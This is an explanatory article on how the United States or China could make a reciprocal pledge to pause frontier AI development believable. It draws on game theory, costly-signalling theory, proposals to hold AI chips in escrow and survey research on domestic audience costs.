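# How a government could make a promise to pause AI believable: tied hands, audience costs and costly signals

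## Why is a government's promise to pause AI hard to believe?

A reciprocal pause pledge is a government's promise to halt specified frontier AI development for as long as a named rival does the same. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. Discussion of such pledges centres on the United States and China because each has companies at or near the front of the field and fears that the other will get ahead.

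People who favour a pause want to give safety research and government time to catch up with AI. AI companies now hand much of their own programming and research to AI systems. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. If this trend continues until AI systems can design their own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, their capabilities could outgrow anyone's ability to understand or control them. But a country that pauses while its rival keeps going may lose a lead that it cannot win back, so before pausing, each wants to be sure the other will too.

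The word "specified" in the definition matters because a government could promise to stop different things, such as very large training runs or the use of AI systems to do AI research. *Pretraining* is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from a vast body of text. It has long been a natural target for regulation because it takes so much computing power. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that developers can get only so far by scaling up pretraining alone, and that this limit could make the field regulators face more diffuse and complex. A rival that pledged to stop only large pretraining runs might therefore be able to advance by another route without breaking its pledge.

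### A promise joined to a threat

The pledge combines a promise, "we stop if you stop", with a threat, "we resume if you resume". A rival that doubts the promise expects to end up stopping alone, while one that doubts the threat thinks it could restart in secret and keep whatever it gained.

Reducing one of these doubts increases the other. Suppose a government shuts down its largest computing clusters and lets its research teams break up. It then has less to restart with, which makes its promise to pause easier to believe but its threat to restart harder to believe. If it keeps the clusters powered and the teams employed, its threat is easier to believe but its promise is harder to believe.

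Simply announcing the pledge does little to resolve either doubt. Economists and political scientists use the term *cheap talk* for a statement that is as easy to make insincerely as sincerely. A government that means to stop would announce a reciprocal pause, but so would one that hopes its rival will stop while its own laboratories quietly keep working. Both would probably use the same words, so the rival learns almost nothing from the announcement.

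The rival needs a *credible commitment*, a promise that others believe because keeping it will still be in the promiser's interest when the time comes. Sincerity is not enough, because a president who means the promise may face different incentives a year later or may have left office.

*Verification*, or confirming that the other side is doing what it said it would, helps with part of the problem. In the newsletter article *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo describes verification technologies as a way for both countries to pace automated AI development without naive trust. Anthropic's essay is less confident that such technologies are near. It distinguishes verifiability from detectability, a lower standard, and argues that even detection is much harder for AI than for other technologies that states have tried to limit, because training runs are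 far easier to hide than missile silos and their inputs have many ordinary uses. The essay cites the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped a whole class of missiles, as a sign that rivals can build verification regimes, but adds that such regimes took decades.

Even perfect verification would show only what a government is doing now. An inspector who finds a data centre idle in March cannot know whether the government will want it idle in October.

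### What the other side wants, and what it will want later

A simple game shows why reassurance can settle some doubts but not others. Two states each choose to pause or race without seeing the other's choice. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1. A state that pauses alone gets 0, the worst result. Whether reassurance can work depends on the payoff for racing alone. The table gives one state's payoffs for two values of that number. All the figures are illustrative.

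| The state's choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if racing alone pays 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Race, if racing alone pays 4 | 4 | 1 |

Racing alone might be worth 2, less than the 3 from a shared pause, perhaps because a state that wins the race is also the first to lose control of what it has built. If the rival pauses with probability *p*, pausing is worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Pausing is better when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, so when *p* is greater than one half.

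Game theorists call this an assurance game. It has two stable outcomes, both pausing and both racing, and which one the states reach depends on what each believes about the other. Two governments that both prefer a pause can still race because each fears the other will, and each then gets a payoff of 1 instead of 3.

The information problem is that a government may not know what the other side wants. If racing alone is worth 2 to one government, it may not know whether the same is true of its rival. If the value for the rival is 4, the rival will race whatever happens, as the next calculation shows. The chance that the rival pauses is therefore at most the chance that its value is 2. A government that puts that chance below one half will race, even if it would like to stop. Good evidence about the rival's aims could persuade it to pause.

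Now suppose racing alone is worth 4. Pausing is still worth 3*p*, while racing is worth 4*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. Racing is better by exactly 1 for every value of *p*, so the state should race even if it is certain that the rival will pause. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of two parties who would both gain from cooperating but each do better by defecting. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied it to AI companies, and it fits governments at least as well.

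Reassurance doesn't help here, because a state with complete proof of its rival's good faith would still race alone for a payoff of 4. A pause requires changing the payoffs. If breaking the pledge lowered a government's payoff by 2, for instance, racing alone would yield 2 instead of 4. The states would then be back in the assurance game, where each is willing to pause if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so.

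The move from one game to the other is gradual. As the payoff for racing alone rises, a state must be more confident that its rival will pause before it prefers to pause itself. With a payoff of 2.5, it must think the chance that its rival will pause is better than two in three. With 2.9, it must think the chance is better than ten in eleven. At 3 and above, even certainty that its rival will pause gives it no reason to prefer pausing.

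A government may sincerely promise to pause AI and later be more tempted to break the promise. This is called the commitment problem. For example, racing while the other side pauses might be worth 2 to a government when the two agree to stop, but 4 a year later, after a discovery makes a restart cheaper or an election brings in a leader who cares more about the lead. A rival that can see this change coming has reason not to stop in the first place, even if it has read the other government's private papers and found only good intentions.

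A promise made under one set of incentives can give way under another, and Anthropic offers a small example. The company once had an internal promise to stop development if continuing became dangerous. Quartz, citing a Bloomberg report, wrote that the company had since retreated from that promise and had attributed the decision to a regulatory climate that had come to put national competitiveness ahead of precaution. No rival was party to the pledge, so the case is weak evidence about reciprocal promises.

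The pledge's threat to resume if the rival races is more believable than its promise to pause. In the game, a state that learns its rival is racing gets 0 by staying paused and 1 by resuming, so it will want to carry out the threat. But it may not find out in time, or may not be able to restart quickly enough for that to matter.

People disagree about which game the United States and China are in, and this accounts for much of the dispute over a pause. President Donald Trump's remark in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", which Castillo and Chan (2026) reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, implies a very high value for racing alone. Someone who thinks an uncontrolled system would ruin its owner along with everybody else would put that value below 3, possibly far below. Both could accept the arithmetic above and still disagree about whether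 a pause is possible, because they disagree about how dangerous the technology is. The game also leaves out time. In a real pause each side can watch the other and respond, so racing alone is an advantage only until the rival notices and catches up.

### Where matters stand in December 2026

As of 8 December 2026, no government appears to have pledged to pause AI if others do. The conditional offers so far have come from companies and their leaders, who cannot commit a government.

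Anthropic made the clearest of these in its June essay. The company wrote that if systems existed to verify that others had stopped, it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause, provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is weaker than a promise to pause. The essay also says that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but it leaves all three open. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* described the proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control, under a heading that said, in effect, that the race cannot slow down.

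In late July, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. It says that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The statement does not ask for a halt. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said that "they don't want a pause" but want to be able to have one later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). State lawmakers went a little further in September. The sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to agree on a pacing framework among themselves, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), but this did not commit any government to anything.

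*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay of 12 September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sets out three steps. In the last, democratic governments attempt to coordinate with authoritarian ones "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". Amodei does not use "pacing" to mean halting training. The essay also calls for the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Castillo and Chan reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, responded with talk of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The exchange illustrates the information problem. A reader in Beijing could take the essay as an invitation to slow down together or as a plan to slow China down, and the text gives some support to both readings.

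After a summit in Washington later that month, the two governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI, due to meet by November. The channel doesn't oblige either side to stop anything, and Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported no major breakthroughs. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has urged Washington to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

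The accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September does not require a pause. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) gave the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reported that the White House was weighing whether to make the accord binding. Even if binding, it would set safety procedures for companies that continue building AI.

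Amodei wrote on X on 6 December that the American industry should not pause on its own, but should pause as part of a global pause that included China. *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (Reuters, 2026) quotes him as calling the chances of China joining "very low" and adding "but we should try". *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (The News International, 2026) quotes him more fully and shows that he was especially doubtful about "keeping it in place for an extended period of time", which is the commitment problem.

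Two days later, Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, responded by calling for "genuine multilateralism" and a global governance framework based on broad consensus. She neither accepted nor rejected a pause, and she did not offer that China would pause if the United States did. According to The News International, President Trump has rejected calls for a pause, arguing that restrictions would give China an edge.

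### Four possible sources of credibility

A government that wanted its rival to believe such a pledge would have to do more than state it. It could pass a law requiring it to pause for as long as its rival does, so that a leader who wanted to restart early would first have to change the law or break it. It could make the promise so publicly that a leader who broke it would lose support at home and trust abroad. It could pay now for the registries, inspectors and chip controls that a pause requires, which a state planning to race would presumably not bother to do. Or it could let an outside body decide when the pause starts and ends, which would take the decision away from the government most tempted to decide wrongly.

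## How can a costly action make a promise of restraint believable?

A binding law, a public promise or an outside arbiter would each make it harder for a government to change its mind. The economist Thomas Schelling showed in the 1950s that limiting your own options in this way can strengthen your position in bargaining.

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer who wants to pay no more than $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. If he just says that $16,000 is his limit, the seller will suspect that he would go higher. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than it is worth to him. The bet makes his stated limit true, and the seller can see that he would refuse to pay more.

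A government could make a promise to pause believable in the same way, by arranging to lose more from restarting than it could gain. Its rival would then not have to trust the government's character.

Schelling saw that the seller could get around the bet by offering the third party a small sum to call it off, since the third party collects nothing if the buyer walks away. The buyer could guard against this by betting with so many people that nobody could afford to buy them all out. Any penalty for restarting AI development has the same weakness if someone can waive it, for example if a legislature can repeal the law or allies can decide to forgive the violation.

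Schelling's examples from government include American negotiators whose position Congress has fixed by law, when Congress will clearly not meet again before the deadline. They also include leaders who stir up the public until it would not let them concede. Such leaders need publicity, because people must be able to see both the promise and whether it was kept. If people cannot tell exactly what would count as keeping the promise, the government can get out of it by reinterpreting it. This is another reason for a pause pledge to be specific about what it halts.

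### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign-Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can use costs to convince another state. In Fearon's model, a defender holds something that a challenger might try to take, and only the defender knows whether it values the thing enough to fight for it. The defender first sends a signal and chooses how costly to make it. The challenger sees the signal and decides whether to press its claim. If it does, the defender fights or gives way.

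Suppose the defender values a border province at 4 and could hold it by fighting a war with losses of 6. Fighting is worth −2 and giving way is worth 0, so it gives way. Now suppose its leader has sworn in public to defend the province and would lose support worth 3 by abandoning it. Giving way is now worth −3, so the defender fights. Fearon called this *tying hands*. The leader arranges to suffer a loss later, but only if he breaks his word.

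If the defender instead spends 3 on military exercises, fighting is worth −5 and giving way is worth −3, so it still gives way. The exercises are a *sunk cost*, which the defender pays whatever it does afterwards. They lower the value of both options equally, so they do not affect its choice.

The spending can still reveal something about how much the defender values the province. A defender that values it at 4 would not spend 6 to keep it, even if the spending were certain to scare the challenger off, but one that values it at 7 would. Because the war also costs 6, the challenger can infer that any defender willing to spend that much on a signal would be willing to fight.

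Fearon found that leaders in his model never bluff with either kind of signal. With tied hands, a leader who means to fight can stake any amount because he does not expect to lose it, so a small stake suggests weakness. Once a leader has staked a large amount, he is no longer bluffing, because he would rather fight than lose it. Fearon also found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs. However, tying hands brings a greater risk of war, because if the challenger presses on anyway, the leader can no longer back down without losing his stake.

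Real signals usually have more than one effect. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilising an army costs money whatever happens and also makes fighting more attractive by raising the chance of winning. Bluffing is possible in his model, so a rival cannot safely assume that every expensive signal is sincere.

Governments may also refuse to tie their hands. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) argues that states avoid binding themselves to go to war because they fear being stuck in the wrong one. He finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 is worded flexibly enough to let a member stay out, and that leaders prefer to sink costs. His argument covers commitments to fight, and he accepts that the balance may differ for other commitments. A government that pauses AI similarly fears having to stay paused while its rival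 races. A reciprocal pledge eases that fear because it lapses if the rival resumes. But that condition also gives a government that wants to restart a reason to accuse its rival of cheating.

### Four kinds of cost

In Fearon's account, a state incurs a sunk cost now, whatever it does later, while it incurs the cost of tied hands later and only if it breaks its word. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that when a state incurs a cost and whether the cost depends on its later actions are separate questions, and that combining the answers gives four kinds of cost.

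He called the first addition an *installment cost*, which the state must pay in the future whatever it does. When the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend the host country, construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. The other addition is a *reducible cost*, which the state pays now but partly recovers if it does what it said it would. For example, a government that threatens war and builds bomb shelters pays for them immediately, but it recovers some of that cost if it fights, because fewer of its people die.

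Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner appear to have been the first to apply this scheme to AI policy, in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The table gives one of their examples for each kind.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does the cost depend on what it does later? | Example from AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test AI models |
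| Sunk cost | Now | No | Large investments in facilities for testing AI |
| Installment cost | Later | No | Keeping account of the AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it recovers part by keeping its word | Investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret |

The last example fits only loosely, because a country that pays for more interpretable models will benefit from them whether or not it keeps its promise to a rival. The investment is therefore weak evidence that the country will keep the promise. A closer match would be a deposit that the government gets back only if it honours the pause.

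The brief also warns that private companies lead much of the work on AI and may have different aims from their governments. A rival deciding whether to believe a pledge will watch both the government and the companies. If the government spends heavily on inspectors while its companies announce plans for ever larger models, the rival may give more weight to the companies' plans.

Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. The threat carried one of the four kinds of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ended at "extremely costly". Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

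| Kind of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost made the threat more believable than no cost only when the cost was reducible. Tied hands and sunk costs helped only when the cost was high. Raising installment costs from 0 to 10 made the threat more believable, but the increase was small enough to be chance. Quek suggests that people discount future costs.

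The ratings in this table are safer to compare within a row than between rows. When the cost was 0, all four descriptions amounted to the same costless threat, yet their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording alone must have made a considerable difference. The participants were also judging a threat to fight, so a government cannot assume that small sunk costs would do as little to make a promise of restraint believable, or that reducible costs would do as much.

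### What each cost does to an opportunist

Suppose a government pledges to pause AI. If its rival does not believe the pledge, both keep racing and the government gets 0. If the rival believes it and stops, a government that keeps its word gets 10. An opportunist gets 15 by restarting in secret after the rival stops. A sincere government would get less than 10 from restarting in secret, perhaps because it fears what it would build. These figures are illustrative and use a different scale from the game in the previous section.

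The rival might decide to believe only a government that has first spent a large sum it cannot recover. A sincere government would spend up to 10 to win the rival's trust, and an opportunist would spend up to 15. The opportunist will therefore match any sum the sincere government is willing to pay. Only the opportunist would spend between 10 and 15, so a sum in that range ought to make the rival more suspicious.

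A penalty for cheating works differently, because the sincere government never incurs it. With a penalty of 6, an opportunist gets 9 from cheating and 10 from keeping its word, so it keeps its word. Any penalty above 5 has this effect.

| Arrangement | Payoff for keeping the pledge | Opportunist's payoff for cheating |
|---|---|---|
| No cost | 10 | 15 |
| Sunk cost of 8 | 2 | 7 |
| Penalty of 6 for cheating | 10 | 9 |
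| Deposit of 6, returned if the government keeps its word | 10 | 9 |
| Penalty of 6, after the prize for cheating rises to 100 | 10 | 94 |

An installment cost of 8 would give the same figures as the sunk cost, since the government owes it whether or not it keeps its promise. The deposit is a reducible cost and gives the same figures as the penalty, but the government has already handed the money over, so nobody has to find the will to punish it later. The holder doesn't have to return the whole deposit. If the government pays 8 and gets back 6 for keeping its word, it ends up with 8 by complying and 7 by cheating.

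With the penalty or the deposit in place, both kinds of government make the pledge and keep it, so the rival cannot tell which kind it is dealing with. Game theorists call this a *pooling* outcome. In a *separating* outcome, different kinds of government act differently and so reveal which kind they are. A rival that wants a pause can be content with pooling, as long as the penalty stays larger than the temptation to break the pledge.

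The last row of the table shows how that can fail. If advances in AI raise the prize for cheating to 100, a penalty of 6 is far too small, and only one above 90 would make the opportunist comply. These sums also assume that the rival is certain to catch a cheat. If it might not, the penalty has to be larger.

Sunk costs can still screen out some insincere governments, those that want less than this opportunist does. One might want only a successful summit and a little goodwill, and gain just 3 from winning its rival's trust. Any sunk cost between 3 and 10 screens out this bluffer, because the sincere government will accept it and the bluffer won't.

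That could be enough to change the rival's decision. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 40% chance that the government is sincere, a 30% chance that it is the opportunist and a 30% chance that it is the bluffer. The government then pays a sunk cost of 5, which rules out the bluffer. The chance that it is sincere rises to 40 out of 70, or about 57%. In the previous section's game, with racing alone worth 2, a chance above 50% was enough for a state to pause. If the rival had been worried only about the opportunist, it would have learned nothing from the same payment.

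### Why restraint is harder to signal than resolve

Sunk costs work as a signal in Fearon's account because the state that most wants a province gains the most by deterring a challenger, and so will spend the most. With a promise of restraint, however, the state with the most to gain from its rival's trust may be the one that plans to abuse it, and that state would then outspend a sincere government.

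Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a rising state can more easily persuade a rival that it will fight than that it means no harm. If it is prepared to fight today, it will probably be even more prepared when it is stronger, so its threats are easy to believe. Its good behaviour is harder to read, because a hostile state would also behave well while it was weak. Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s, which cooperated with American-led institutions. American observers knew that it would have had reason to do so even if it intended to challenge them later. Similarly, a government that is behind in AI would benefit from a pause whatever its long-term aims, so its enthusiasm for one is weak evidence that those aims are peaceful.

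Showing restraint can also weaken an honest state. A state that buys weapons to show that it will fight can use them if war comes, so it recovers some of the cost. A peaceful state that gives up weapons becomes more vulnerable, including to countries outside the agreement. Honest states may therefore send only weak signals, which dishonest states can copy. In a pause between the United States and China, either government, if sincere, would lose ground from the first day to any third country that kept developing AI.

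Tying hands would avoid this cost, but Yoder argues that it is less often available for promises of restraint. A public that distrusts the rival may not object when its own leader breaks a promise to that rival. Researchers have tested this possibility in experiments. Yoder also cites Fearon's doubt that leaders can tie hands over the long run, when circumstances change and different people take office. Fearon thought that sunk costs might then be the only feasible signals. If so, the only signals a sincere government can send over the long run are ones an opportunist can match.

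Finally, a rival may not know why a state is holding back. Yoder discusses China's push for control of the South China Sea, which could be about natural resources, military power, control of shipping or national identity. Some of these motives would worry the United States much more than others, and China has reason to stress the harmless ones. A halt in AI training could be just as ambiguous. The government might fear the technology, or it might be short of chips or electricity and plan to resume when it has more.

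Yoder leaves open the possibility of reassurance. He suggests that the state receiving the signal can help by taking some precautions whatever the other side does, so that a hostile state has less to gain by pretending. In the worked example, if the rival kept enough chips and researchers ready to respond to a secret restart, and this cut the prize for cheating from 15 to 9, the opportunist would do better to keep its word even without a penalty.

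### A promise not to exploit an AI lead

In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Patell, of the research organisation GovAI, and Guest, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, apply the theory of costly signals to a different promise about AI. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use an overwhelming lead in AI to threaten their survival. An adversary that doubted this might start a war to prevent that lead. In their model, adapted from Fearon's, a government that may be restrained or aggressive sends a signal, and its adversary decides whether to attack. If the adversary does not attack, the government gains its lead and chooses whether to exploit it.

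Their formal results match the worked example. No sunk or installment cost distinguishes the aggressive government from the restrained one, because the aggressive government has more to gain by avoiding an attack. A penalty makes both kinds hold back if it is at least as large as the aggressive government's gain from exploiting its lead. Tied hands can also distinguish the two if an aggressive government would rather fight now than leave its lead unused. A large enough penalty will then stop it from making the promise, and its refusal will reveal that it is aggressive. A pause pledge with a heavy penalty might likewise expose a government that prefers an open race to a shared pause, since it would have no reason to sign.

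Patell and Guest argue that AI makes two problems with costly signals worse. One is the *power-shift problem*: a signal has to convince others that the government will keep its promise even when it is far more powerful. If AI brings enormous economic growth, a sum that seems huge now may later seem trivial. A state that can dominate the others may also stop caring what they think of it. The worked example represents this shift by raising the prize from 15 to 100.

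This problem is less severe for a pause, at least at first. Patell and Guest consider the hardest case, in which the United States is certain to gain its lead and only then decides what to do with it. A pause is meant to stop either side from getting that far. A government that cheated in the first few months would still need trading partners, allies and perhaps foreign chips, so losing them would hurt. If it cheats undetected for long enough, it may build a lead so large that the penalty no longer matters. This risk is greater for a pause than for the promise that Patell and Guest study, because a country will usually notice a threat to its survival but may not notice a training run in a rival's data centre.

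The *type-shift problem* is the part of the commitment problem that arises because a government's intentions can change, either after an election or because its leader grows more ambitious as the prize gets closer. Patell and Guest derive a limit on how much of this risk an adversary will accept. Let *p* be the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive, *c* the adversary's loss from war, and *V* its greater loss from falling victim to the other side's lead. The adversary's expected loss is *pV* if it waits and *c* if it attacks, so it will wait only if *p* is no larger than *c*/*V*. For example, if falling victim would mean losing its independence, and that would be five times as bad as war, the adversary will accept at most a one in five chance that the government turns aggressive.

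The calculation assumes that a government that turned aggressive would exploit its lead. But in Patell and Guest's own model, it would not do so if the penalty still exceeded its gain. A change of government is therefore dangerous mainly when the new leader values the prize too highly for the penalty to deter them. To be safe, the penalty has to be large enough to deter the most ambitious leader who might plausibly take over.

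The type-shift problem applies fully to a pause, and gets worse the longer the pause lasts, because there is more time for a government set on restarting to come to power. If the chance of that were 10% each year, the chance of it happening within five years would be about 41%.

### What Patell and Guest make of each cost

Patell and Guest doubt that tied hands alone would be enough. They question whether American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary when the country seemed to gain from it, and whether other states could punish a country with overwhelming power. The doubt about voters applies equally to a promise to pause AI, but the doubt about other states applies less while neither side has a decisive lead.

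They consider sunk and installment costs poorly suited to making a promise of restraint believable, for the reason shown in the formal results. They allow that sunk costs might help indirectly, because voters may be angrier about a broken promise if the government has also wasted money on it. This judgment is a little too harsh for a pause, because a rival may also worry about bluffers with modest aims, and a sunk cost can screen them out.

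They consider reducible costs among the more promising signals because these put something concrete at stake and do not depend on angry voters or influential allies. However, it is hard to make the stake large enough.

Patell and Guest also discuss *foreclosure guarantees*, measures that would make exploitation impossible instead of expensive. For example, the United States could build only AI systems that lacked dangerous abilities or refused to use them. Adversaries would then need proof that it had no secret systems and that later systems would have the same limits. For a pause, the nearest equivalent would be to destroy the chips needed for frontier development. This would strengthen the promise to stop but weaken the threat to resume.

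Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the adversary is unsure whether an overwhelming lead is possible, or whether the United States would want to use it. The adversary then needs only enough reassurance to decide against war. Similarly, a rival considering a pause needs only enough confidence to judge that stopping is the better choice.

### Holding assets in escrow

Patell and Guest's main example of a reducible cost is *escrow*, in which an independent third party holds assets on behalf of others. The United States would hand over money or other resources and forfeit them if it broke its promise. The deposit could in principle be as large as necessary, but Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to escrow today, and they see three difficulties with the design.

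One difficulty is deciding when to return the deposit. If the holder returns it on a fixed date, an aggressive government can break its word the day after. Patell and Guest suggest depositing something the owner can keep using while it is held, such as AI chips. The United States could place a large number of chips in a country over which it had little control and operate them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them.

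Setting the size of the deposit is also difficult, because an amount that politicians would accept may be too small to matter to a government with powerful AI. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as treasured historical objects.

The remaining problem is that a government strong enough to dominate its adversaries might seize its deposit back. The holder could guard against this by destroying the assets as soon as it noticed a violation, so the government would have to attack the holder and the adversary at the same time to recover them.

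Escrow might work better for a pause than for the promise for which Patell and Guest propose it. Neither side would yet have the overwhelming power needed to recover its deposit by force. Chips are also useful for cheating, so handing them over would reduce the temptation to cheat as well as increase the penalty. In the worked example, the deposit must be worth more than 5 to make the opportunist comply. If sending chips abroad lowered the prize for cheating from 15 to 12, a deposit worth more than 2 would be enough. The host would have to check what the owner was running on the chips, because the owner could otherwise use remote access to continue the work it had promised to stop.

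The two sides would also need to agree on when each got its chips back. If one cheated, the other would want its chips back immediately so it could resume, and every week of delay would add to the cheater's lead. Somebody would have to decide whether either side had cheated, and the two governments would probably disagree. A government facing the loss of its chips could also offer the holder money or favours to return them, the kind of pressure that worried Schelling. He imagined institutions that would resist such offers because their business depended on a reputation for never renegotiating. A country hosting chips for both the United States and China would need an equally strong reason to refuse.

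## Do leaders pay a price at home when they back down?

Schelling's house buyer could protect his bet by making it with so many people that nobody could buy them all out. A leader who makes a commitment in front of the whole country does something similar, but stakes approval and votes. Political scientists use the term *audience cost* for the political harm a leader suffers at home for breaking a public threat or promise. If audience costs are large, a government can tie its hands just by speaking in public, and a public pledge to pause AI would be much more believable than a promise it could break without consequences.

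### From a public threat to a locked-in leader

The idea goes back to Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), which models a crisis as a war of attrition, a contest in which each side waits for the other to give up. At every moment each leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down loses whatever is in dispute and also incurs an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes on.

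In the previous section's example of the border province, fighting is worth −2 to the defender, and giving way is worth 0 at the start of the crisis. If each week of public threats adds 1 to the audience cost, giving way is worth −1 after one week, which is still better than fighting. After three weeks it is worth −3, so the defender would rather fight.

A leader who does not intend to fight does best to back down early, before doing so would cause more political damage at home. So the longer a leader stays in the crisis, the more likely it is that they mean to fight. The growing political damage they would face for backing down can also make them willing to fight when they were not at the beginning, as in the third week of the example. A rival that sees this happen should back down. But if both leaders become committed to fighting before either notices, they may go to war over something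 that neither thought worth a war.

Fearon added that audience costs probably rise faster in democracies than in other states. If the defender's voters added 3 a week to the audience cost of retreat instead of 1, the defender would be locked in after a single week. He predicted that democracies would win more of their crises, make fewer threatening moves they might have to abandon, and need fewer escalating steps to convince one another.

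Slantchev points out in *Audience Costs Theory and Its Audiences* that this link to democracy is not part of the model. Fearon called the link a "plausible working hypothesis". The model also assumes that audience costs exist, without explaining why anyone would impose them.

### Why would citizens punish a bluff?

Voters may punish a leader for backing down from a threat of war for several reasons, even if the war would have been a mistake. Fearon argued that a leader's opponents at home deplore the country's loss of credibility or honour abroad. Other scholars have suggested that voters take an empty threat as a sign of incompetence, since a capable leader would not have made it. Some citizens may also dislike leaders who say one thing and do another.

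In *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, Slantchev (2006) proposed that citizens punish leaders for policies they would have rejected had they known as much as the leader did. On this view, a broken threat matters mainly as evidence that the policy was bad. *Accountability of Politicians in International Crises and the Nature of Audience Cost* treats punishment as a way for citizens to manage a leader who is too ready to start crises. In its model, a leader is always less likely to stay in office after backing down than after leaving things alone.

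How voters would react to a broken promise to pause AI depends on why they dislike leaders backing down. Those who care about their country's word should resent it whatever the reason, but those who are judging competence or policy may forgive or even reward a leader who restarts development for what seems a good reason.

### What survey experiments measure

Tomz (2007) produced the first direct evidence on whether leaders lose public approval when they back down, in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*. He asked Americans to judge a president's response after one country invaded another. Some participants read that the president had said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that the president had threatened to push the invader back, then did nothing when the invasion continued. The United States stayed out in both versions, so any difference in approval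 was due to the empty threat.

Tomz randomly varied the invader's political system, motive and power, and whether American interests were at stake. He also varied how far the president escalated, from words alone to a show or limited use of force. The president lost support for making an empty threat across a wide range of conditions, and lost more the further the escalation had gone. In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues report that 72% attributed their disapproval to the president's inconsistency. Excluding those who thought the president incompetent for misreading the situation lowers the figure to 61%.

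The prospect of losing support at home ties a leader's hands only if backing down would lose more support than going ahead. If retreating would lower a president's approval by ten points and fighting an unpopular war would lower it by fifteen, the president still has a political reason to retreat. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, noted that Tomz had not made this comparison. They ran two large survey experiments that measured approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war.

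The participants who read about an empty threat might also have objected to the threat itself. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) separated the *inconsistency cost* of going back on a threat from the *belligerence cost* of threatening force at all. They found that much of what earlier experiments had counted as punishment for inconsistency was dislike of the threat.

The two costs have different effects on credibility. Suppose that making a threat lowers a president's approval from 60% to 48%, and abandoning it lowers approval further, to 40%. An experiment like Tomz's would measure an audience cost of 20 points. But the president loses 12 of those points by making the threat and does not regain them by carrying it out, so they are a sunk cost. Only the other 8 points give the president a reason to follow through.

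*What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) raises a similar doubt about competence. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) describes one version of the experiment, in which participants learned whether the president's Pentagon advisers expected an intervention to succeed. When the advisers expected success, participants thought less of a president who had stayed out from the start, which narrowed the gap between staying out and backing down. The measured audience cost of a broken threat therefore depends partly on what people think of the policy, which a leader cannot change just by making a commitment.

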